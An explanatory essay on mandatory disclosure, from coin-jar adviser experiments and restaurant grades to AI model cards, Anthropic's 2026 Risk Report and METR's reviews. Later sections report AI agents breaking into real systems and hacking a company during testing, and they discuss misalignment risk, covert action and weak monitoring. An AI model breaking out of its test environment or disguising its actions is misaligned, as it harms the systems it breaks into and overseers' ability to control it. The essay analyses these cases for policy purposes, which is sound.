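The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that these critics of mandatory disclosure overreach and ignore many situations in which it does seem to work. *TMI? Why the Optimal Architecture of Disclosure Remains TBD*, a review by the legal scholar Ryan Bubb, treats the best design for disclosure as an open question.

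A stronger reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that disclosure can work even if they are right about readers, because it doesn't need to be read. Suppose a law makes car manufacturers publish how easily each model rolls over. Most buyers may never look at the ratings, but a manufacturer that expects a bad one can redesign the car, which protects every buyer. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, argue that disclosure tends to work best this way, by changing the behaviour of the people it is about, and they cite rollover ratings as a success.

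This reply depends on the evidence that firms improve when they have to disclose, but some experiments suggest that disclosing can make people behave worse.

### Advisers who gave worse advice after a disclosure

A financial adviser who earns a commission on a fund has a conflict of interest when she recommends it. The usual remedy is to require her to disclose the conflict. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this remedy in 2005 with jars of coins. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, reports the experiment in detail.

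The 147 participants, all students, played one of two roles. Estimators guessed how much money was in each of six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggestion for an estimator. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of those groups a bold note below the suggestion disclosed this.

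| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy (disclosed) | Adviser paid for high guesses (not disclosed) | Adviser paid for high guesses (disclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount above adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
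| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict seemed to discount the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advisers had raised it by $4. These estimators made larger errors than those who weren't warned. They also earned less, although the difference in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

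Cain offers two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect estimators to discount what they say. They may also feel morally licensed to mislead because the other side has had fair warning.

People tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed a guess towards the truth. The average guess in the disclosed group, $18.14, almost exactly matched the jars' true average of $18.16, and the errors were larger only because individual guesses varied so much. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,500. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice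 significantly this time, but the effects on earnings were similar.

Cain also describes a smaller experiment that is closer to the notice on a chatbot. Students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some read a vague caution, modelled on those in the finance industry, that whoever supplied the figure "may have been trying to get you to answer one way or another". Others learned whether the figure was too high or too low, or that it was random. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the figures, and none of the cautions made a significant difference.

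If licensing affects companies as it affects students, a developer that has published a fault might feel less pressure to repair it. The analogy is loose, because Cain's advisers made money from each misled client, while a developer gains nothing from a false answer about medicines. It is closer for sycophancy, which may benefit the developer by bringing users back. Companies also face more scrutiny than anonymous students. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied coin-jar advisers who had reputations to protect. They still warn that disclosure can make matters worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

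### Advisers who avoided the conflict

The advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not refuse their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein suspected that disclosure would affect advisers differently if they could. In their experiment, estimators saw only nine dots from a grid of 900 and had to guess how many of the 900 were filled, while the advisers knew the answer.

In the first experiment, advisers couldn't avoid being paid for high guesses. In the second and third, they chose between earning $5 if the estimator was accurate and $10 if the estimator guessed at least 100 dots too high. The third also had a group of advisers who could choose whether to disclose.

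| Experiment | Disclosure | Advisers with a conflict | Average exaggeration (dots) | Estimators within 10 dots of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conflict unavoidable (97 pairs) | None | 100% | 29 | 27.5% |
| | Required | 100% | 92 | 13.0% |
| 2: conflict avoidable (101 pairs) | None | 63% | 62 | 14% |
| | Required | 33% | 8 | 35% |
| 3: conflict avoidable (248 pairs) | None | 39% | 57 | 30% |
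| | Required | 16% | 23 | 51% |
| | Voluntary | 24% | 32 | 52% |

The first experiment reproduced the perverse result with the coins. In the other two, disclosure roughly halved the share of advisers who accepted the conflict of interest, and estimators did much better. Most of the improvement came from advisers who declined the conflict, so estimators did not have to work out how much to distrust them. In the second experiment, 74% of the advisers who declined gave an ethical reason, and they earned less on average than those who accepted.

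Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as required disclosure, but the researchers had told estimators when an adviser chose not to disclose. Outside the laboratory, people often don't notice that something hasn't been disclosed. Sah and Loewenstein cite research showing that films that studios don't show to critics before release earn more than films with bad reviews, because some filmgoers don't suspect that the studio has something to hide. A chatbot user would be even less likely to notice that a developer had left a test out of a system card.

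Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are less hopeful about disclosure in general. They argue that it works best in experiments where the adviser is unrealistically obviously lying on purpose. A doctor with a research grant from a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug, so she sees no need to give anything up, and her patient has no apparent reason to suspect her.

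These experiments suggest treating AI faults that developers can avoid differently from those they can't. A developer that had to announce "this model flatters you more than our last one did" might train the flattery out first. But no developer can yet build a model that never errs, so one that has to admit its chatbot can make mistakes can't avoid the admission by fixing the model, just as some of the advisers couldn't avoid their conflict of interest.

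### Food labels that changed the food

Studies of food labels show how real firms respond to disclosure. Shangguan and colleagues (2019) pooled 60 studies with 111 groups of participants or products in 11 countries. They found that labels affected both what people ate and what manufacturers put into their products, as Medical Xpress' *Front and center* (2018) reported.

Trans fats are the clearest case of manufacturers changing their products after a disclosure rule. They raise the risk of heart disease and were widely used in packaged food. From 1 January 2006, an American rule required labels to state the amount. According to *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children*, manufacturers then substantially reformulated their foods to reduce or remove trans fats, so even shoppers who never read labels would have eaten less of them. Manufacturers also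 faced other pressures at the time, so the rule may not explain all of the change.

How manufacturers respond to a label depends on its form. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a systematic review, found 26 articles on whether labels on the front of packets led manufacturers to change their recipes. Some labels interpret the numbers for the shopper, for instance with a red light for high salt. All but one of the articles on interpretive labels found some effect on recipes. The two studies of labels that gave figures without interpretation found none. A red light is more embarrassing to a manufacturer than a figure such as "1.8 g", and the manufacturer can remove it by using less salt.

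Chile requires warnings on packaged foods that are high in sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories, and it tightened the limits in stages. *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages* found that manufacturers cut sodium in most savoury foods. At first they mostly cut it in products with low or moderate sodium levels, but after the final stage the cuts extended to the saltiest products. Saturated fat changed less, and the share of products over the saturated fat limit fell by only 4.7 percentage points, possibly because the fat is part of ingredients such as milk and oil and so is harder to remove.

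The study could not determine whether manufacturers had replaced the sodium with salt substitutes. A developer could make a similar substitution in response to a label, reducing the fault that the label measures but introducing another that it doesn't.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County is the most celebrated success for disclosure. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county responded within a month with an ordinance on hygiene grades, and from January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card showing its grade. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card in the window.

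Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* reports three effects of restaurant hygiene grade cards. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Customers began to respond to hygiene, and a restaurant with an A took in 5% more revenue than it would have with a B, although hygiene had made no difference to revenue before the cards. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

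The fall in illness was the most important finding, because inspectors might simply have become more generous with their scores. To isolate the effect of the grades, Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles (LA) with the rest of California (CA). If F is the average of the logarithm of hospital admissions for foodborne illness, the basic comparison is

effect = (F in LA after − F in LA before) − (F in CA after − F in CA before)

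The second bracket removes any change that affected the whole state. Admissions for other digestive disorders served as a further check, since cleaner kitchens shouldn't affect them. The method works only if, without the grades, illness in Los Angeles would have followed the same trend as illness elsewhere.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that restaurant grades in Los Angeles probably did not cause the fall in hospital admissions that Jin and Leslie had attributed to them. They extended Jin and Leslie's hospital data from 1995 to 1999 to cover 1983 to 2009, and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method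 to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect".

They found a second problem in the statistical model, which assumed that foodborne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. The effect disappeared when they dropped this assumption and used Southern California as the comparison.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion for the state as a whole. But they acknowledged that the decline was pronounced only relative to central and northern California, and was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. The rest of Southern California seems the better comparison, since it had the same outbreak. The grades might have improved kitchens there too, for example if restaurant chains raised their standards across the region, but that would need separate evidence.

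The grades may still have prevented some illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader point out in a summary of their work that better designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so those still stand. The grades probably changed how restaurants scored and where people ate, but nobody knows whether fewer people fell ill.

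That significantly weakens the case for disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after the original study, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. An influential theory of "targeted transparency" based its model of restaurant grading entirely on the Los Angeles evidence.

Grades can also become unreliable. The Transparency Policy Project describes grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Ho and colleagues mention another study that concluded that report cards on heart surgery had made society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. A hospital can lower its death rate by operating better, but also by avoiding the sickest patients.

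More recent evidence supports the narrower claim that grades affect customers and restaurants. *Digitizing Disclosure* studied what happened when Yelp, a review website, posted hygiene scores for restaurants in San Francisco. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced intentions to buy by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to receive a second one.

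### How cigarette labels became a legal defence

The United States introduced the world's first warnings on cigarette packets in 1966. The original label said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", about as specific as the warning that an AI system "can make mistakes". Congress strengthened the wording in a 1969 act, which also barred the states from imposing any requirement "based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of cigarettes that carried the required label.

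Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family pursued her claims against Liggett and two other cigarette manufacturers, and the case reached the US Supreme Court as *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992). The manufacturers argued that federal law pre-empted, or overrode, the family's state-law claims because Congress had decided what the warning should say and they had printed it.

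The Court accepted much of this argument. Damages can impose a requirement on a company just as a statute can, so the 1969 act blocked any claim that later advertising or promotion should have carried more or clearer warnings. It also blocked the claim that the companies' advertising had neutralised the official warning, for instance by making smoking look healthy.

Other claims survived:

- that the companies had failed to warn adequately before the 1969 act applied
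- that they had broken an express promise about their cigarettes
- that they had lied about material facts, or hidden them where state law required disclosure by some route other than advertising
- that they had conspired to mislead the public about the dangers
- that they had been negligent in testing and research, as long as the claim didn't depend on advertising or promotion.

The label thus protected the manufacturers from claims that they had warned too little, but not from claims that they had lied. This protection existed only because Congress had written it into the statute. A notice that a company writes itself provides no such protection, although a future law prescribing the wording of AI warnings could create it if the drafters were careless.

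A user's knowledge of the danger can also help a manufacturer by shifting responsibility to the user. The jury at Cipollone's trial found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966, but it awarded nothing on that claim because it held Cipollone mostly responsible for running a known risk. This is the argument from consent again, applied to someone who had become addicted before cigarettes carried warning labels.

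Tobacco manufacturers had used the weak warning as a defence, but they went to court to stop stronger ones. Brewer and colleagues recount that in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled for companies that had challenged nine pictorial warnings, and said that the government had not provided "a shred of evidence" that such pictures reduce smoking. Strong and colleagues reported in 2021 that more than 120 countries required pictures, while the American plan was still before the courts.

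### What the successes have in common

The disclosures that changed behaviour tend to be simple, to reach people when they are deciding, to let them compare products and to suggest something easy to do. They also hurt the firm when the news is bad. The ratings in this table are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Disclosure | Simple | Timely | Comparable | Easy to act on | Costly to the firm if the news is bad |
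|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grade | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trans fat on a food label | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Picture on a cigarette packet | Yes | Yes | No | No, for an addicted smoker | Somewhat |
| Adviser's unavoidable conflict | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Software licence | No | No | Rarely | No | No |
| One-line chatbot notice | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
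| AI system card | No | No | Hardly | No | Sometimes |

A list of features drawn up after the results are known will always fit them fairly well. The pictures on cigarette packs do some good without having every feature on the list, perhaps because a frightening image makes up for much of what is missing.

The one-line notice on a chatbot is visible when people use the product, but it shares little else with the successful disclosures. It appears when someone asks about medicines, but also when he asks for a limerick. Its instruction to check doesn't specify what to check. Most importantly, it puts the developer at no disadvantage, since its rivals display much the same sentence. A restaurant can improve a C hygiene grade by cleaning its kitchen, whereas a developer that halves its error rate still has to print "can make mistakes".

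System cards fail on nearly everything that matters to an ordinary user, but they can contain bad news that experts notice. They are similar in this way to food labels that gave figures without interpretation. Both studies of such labels found that manufacturers did not change their recipes. The comparison may be unfair, though, because a few expert readers can embarrass an AI company more easily than a few shoppers can embarrass a food manufacturer.

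A chatbot could provide a notice with all five features by showing a grade and a link to a pharmacist beside each answer about medicines. The grade would reflect the chatbot's accuracy on such questions, which an outside body would measure in the same way for every chatbot. A developer with a C would have reason to improve its model before its users moved to a rival with an A. But it could also raise its grade by making the model refuse the hardest questions, much as a hospital can turn away its sickest patients, so the outside body would have to count refusals too.

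## What AI developers' published reports contain and what they change

Food labels and restaurant grades put pressure on firms partly because the firms don't decide what must appear on them. AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what to report. A few publish hundreds of pages, but many publish a reporting form without filling it in.

### Risk sections that nobody filled in

The largest audits of model cards cover Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload an AI model for others to download. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 450,000 cards from July 2024. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those had the same text as another card.

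Most of the developers had not even borrowed one another's warnings, although that is what it sounds like. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, breaks down the cards more fully.

| Cards | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All model cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| Cards with a section on risk | 64,116 | 14% |
| Cards with substantive information about risk | 9,668 | 2.1% |
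| Cards left after removing duplicates | 2,672 | 0.6% |

In 52,983 cases, the "risk section" was only the default template, which asks the developer to describe the risks. The 14% figure is therefore far too high, and the 96% figure mostly counts unfilled templates. Actual copying is also less serious than it sounds, because many models on the site are adapted from other models and inherit their faults, so the original warnings may still apply.

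Risk sections were already rare in 2022, when 17% of cards had one, and two years later the share was 14%. The share of all cards with substantive information about risk fell more sharply, from at least 13% to 2.1%. The number of cards with this information roughly doubled, while the total number of cards grew fourteenfold.

Many of these models come from hobbyists and small teams, and any that nobody downloads pose no risk to users. An earlier analysis that Rao and colleagues cite found risk sections on 39% of the 100 most downloaded models, which is above the average but still a minority. The audits provide very little information about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main products people use through the companies' own services.

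Even the completed sections vary in how specific they are. Some developers wrote only that a model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion". Others named dialects that a model handles badly, or reported that it often misjudges one emotion, such as fear, which someone choosing emotion-detection software could act on.

Better reports seem to help people choose a model. Rao and colleagues built a tool that drafts a report listing a model's likely uses, the risks of each use and possible mitigations. They asked 115 developers, designers and media professionals to choose between two models for a task in the media industry. People with the fuller reports gave better arguments for their choices and decided more cautiously. The task was hypothetical, so the study can't show whether better reports prevent harm.

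### What developers warn about and what goes wrong

Rao and colleagues also compared the risks that developers named with the risks that worry researchers and with harms that have already happened. They used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the cards, and reduced these to 2,863 distinct risks. They took researchers' views from the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, and the harms from 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports.

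Developers wrote most about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions, compared with 27% of recorded incidents) and about technical failures and limitations (37%, compared with 24%). The table shows the other categories.

| Kind of risk | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, disinformation and other malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
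| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The comparison counts all 37,401 mentions, so a warning that appears on a hundred cards counts a hundred times.

The largest gap concerns malicious use, which Rao and colleagues call a blind spot. Better warnings probably would not close it. In one recorded case, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. A model card would not have deterred the scammers, and their victims, like the builder whom a chatbot accused of fraud, had no reason to read one.

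Overreliance accounts for 2% of recorded incidents, but this is weak evidence that developers are right to say so little about it, because the database depends on news coverage. Newspapers cover a warehouse robot that bursts a can of bear spray and injures workers, but they probably would not cover the man who spent two nights in hospital after asking a chatbot about his tablets. His doctors might never learn that a chatbot was involved.

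### How much the large companies reveal

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers the bigger companies. Its 100 indicators are pieces of information that a company could disclose about its main model, including how it was built and how people use it. In the 2025 edition, published that December, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The leading American laboratories scored in the middle. The index suggests that such companies do well enough to avoid embarrassment and have little reason to aim higher.

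The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 edition changed some indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. The 2025 edition measures only openness, so a company can score well for publishing its test results even if those results are bad.

Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once people were using their models. The last of these matters most to users because, while tests before release show how a model behaves under test conditions, a developer's records after release could show how many people relied on a wrong answer about medicines and what happened to them.

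### The warnings that dropped out of medical answers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou measured how often chatbots' medical answers included disclaimers. They gave successive models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions). The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for written questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for images.

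The man with the tablets would therefore almost certainly have seen no warning in the answer, only the standing notice below the chat window.

It is harder to say how much protection users lost, because the study counted phrases and did not measure harm. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it stated that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice, so telling the user to see a doctor was not enough. The reply "ring your pharmacist before you take both" would not have counted, though it is much more useful than "I am not a doctor". The experiments on general warnings also give little reason to think that the old disclaimers prevented many mistakes. The study's figures end with the models of 2025.

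The decline does show how easily a developer can withdraw a warning of this kind. Unlike a cigarette manufacturer, which has to print the warnings the law prescribes, an AI company can train a new model that no longer adds the warning, and most users will never notice.

### A long report with bad news in it

The most detailed reports come from a handful of companies, and outsiders have checked very few of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is one of the few they have checked. The 186-page report covers three possible catastrophes: misalignment (an AI system pursuing ends that its makers would reject), AI that automates AI research, and chemical or biological weapons. Although these don't include ordinary errors, such as a wrong answer about blood pressure tablets, the report is a good test of what a thorough disclosure can achieve.

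*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted that the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so nobody was alerted.

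Anthropic then had a model search everything those people had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from tests of the model's defences, and 62 came from neither.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least this bad, but not that the company would reveal them all. The disclosure did not cause the repair, because the gap had closed in April, before the public heard about it in August.

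Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". As Mowshowitz explains, the argument divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind Anthropic knows about, an unknown kind that affects most of what a model does, and an unknown kind that appears only in certain contexts. The total is

risk = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

where p is the probability that a kind of misalignment exists, h is the harm to expect if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. Nobody can measure most of these quantities, so Anthropic defends its estimates with eight claims. The first is that its models probably can't do much harm covertly, because in tests they are bad at reasoning without showing it and at disguising their actions. Anthropic lists the possibility that it is wrong about this among the report's limitations.

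Mowshowitz accepted that the risk was probably low for the time being, but found parts of Anthropic's argument weak. Anthropic describes eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely, but in his view this does not rule out others. He also doubted that the company would notice a problem, since Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests and Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old transcripts.

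### What outside reviewers added

In October, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

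Their agreement rests mostly on h being small in the formula, and less on p or u. This makes the reassurance short-lived. Good safeguards might still work on next year's model, but developers are trying to overcome the limited capabilities that keep h small. The report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and the company has since released more capable ones.

The reviewers also read material that Anthropic left out of the public version, including examples that led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A member of the public who carefully read all 186 pages would therefore have been too reassured, and could not have known this from the text.

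METR (2026) had already found a similar mismatch between evidence and conclusion in May, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. Much of the evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

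Both reviews suggest that Anthropic's conclusions were probably right but that its published reasons did not establish them. The second point is more useful to someone deciding how far to trust the company's next report.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review "relatively lightweight", and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

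The terms have since improved. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

### What stayed out of public view

Even without a veto, a company can withhold a lot of information. In November METR published a second, deeper investigation, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk and to indicate where a redaction mattered.

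One difference between the public and private versions of the August report has become public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet ...". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

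The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two, or that Anthropic thought the estimate might be wrong. This uncertainty mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

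Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This reason has some merit, since publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the risk under discussion. Withholding the information could also benefit Anthropic commercially, because it has competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

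Readers of a company's accounts rely on an auditor's judgement too, but the auditor applies settled rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. She therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can argue about it and develop better standards.

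Others doubt that METR is independent enough for the job. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. None of this shows that METR got anything wrong, and a captive reviewer would be unlikely to criticize Anthropic as METR has. But when a company withholds more evidence, the public has to place more trust in the reviewers who were allowed to see it.

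### What the law requires

California and the European Union now require some of this reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The European Union's obligations for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those providers in August 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
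|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those posing "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A report with each new model. Large developers must add a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk, and publish a safety framework | A summary of the training data. Firms that sign the code of practice also publish summaries of their safety documents where necessary |
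| What goes to the authorities | Serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Large developers also send summaries of the risks from using models internally | Technical documents on request, and serious incidents for models with systemic risk |
| What they must do | Large developers must follow their own framework | For models with systemic risk, test the model, assess and mitigate the risks, and keep it secure |
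| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires large developers to write down how they will manage catastrophic risk and to follow that plan, but it doesn't set a level of safety they must meet. The European rules go further because they require mitigation directly. Firms that sign the code of practice also commit not to release a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable, although they help define what is acceptable.

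SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The European Commission can fine a provider that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

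Under SB 53, developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. These requirements would not have helped a reader of Anthropic's August report learn how good the company's monitoring was.

Neither set of rules does much to protect the man with the tablets. SB 53 would not treat a chatbot that sent one person to hospital every day as a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

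The California law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since lawyers will prefer short rules if a developer can be punished for breaking its own. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Calvin says the framework contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

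Both laws were still in force in late 2026. Anthropic had circulated a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

### Did a report ever hold up a release?

Developers have delayed models and added safeguards for safety reasons, but it is usually hard to give a published report the credit.

There is better evidence that testing changes what developers do. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal evaluations showed significant progress in cybersecurity and in writing code. Amodei says that Anthropic has very strong safeguards against biological weapons because of worrying results in trials of whether its models could help people make them. System cards report tests like these, but the companies might have run them even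 without publishing the results, since their own safety policies depend on them.

Accidents have also slowed development. In August, X-Risk Daily reported that OpenAI would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems, after one of its AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during testing. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company had made since then. Disclosing the break-ins may have made Anthropic act sooner, but the break-ins were reason enough to act.

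Preparing evidence for an outsider had the clearest effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for such break-ins. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR at its request, Anthropic found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It might not have found this incident without METR's request. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

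Reviews have changed the documents too. Anthropic and METR both revised their drafts during the process that led to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). After METR criticized the February 2026 report, it expected Anthropic to correct the public version. These are improvements in the reporting and did not make any model safer.

Timing may explain why system cards have had so little visible effect. A card comes out with the model, after the developer has trained it, tested it and decided to sell it. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that regular assessments of a whole company were much more promising for judging misalignment than reports on one model at its public release. Company-wide assessments can also cover models that are never released. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", a system somewhat more capable than its best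 released model. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so no launch would have prompted a system card for it.

### Would penalties make developers less candid?

Developers and their defenders have a serious argument against using these disclosures to hold developers liable. A company that looks hard for faults and publishes what it finds creates a record that it knew about the danger, while a rival that barely looked has no such record. Courts that treat the record as an admission will punish the more careful company, and its lawyers will advise it to test less and write more vaguely.

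Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had gone eleven months without filters, and the next day's headline was about 133 million unfiltered chats. Companies that said nothing about their contractors got no headline, and nobody outside them knows whether their filters were on.

American courts already accept a version of this argument. Under rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person generally can't use a company's repairs after an accident to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. Otherwise, companies might hesitate to make repairs. But the rule doesn't exclude evidence that the company knew about the fault before the accident and left it alone.

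Withholding test results gives a developer little protection, because an injured person's lawyers can often obtain unpublished results and internal emails raising concerns. A developer protects itself much better by never running the test. Liability rules alone can't easily prevent that, which is a good reason to make testing compulsory, as the European rules do for the most powerful models.

Compulsory reporting also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of reporting risks honestly, because rivals have to report too. It does less to prevent vague reports, since a developer can comply by writing "the model makes mistakes" unless the rule specifies what to measure and how.

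Some people would prefer developers to report their worst findings to a regulator in confidence. Confidential reporting would probably be franker, and it is clearly right for details that could help someone build a weapon. But users would learn nothing from it, and independent critics could not point out flaws in the developers' reasoning.

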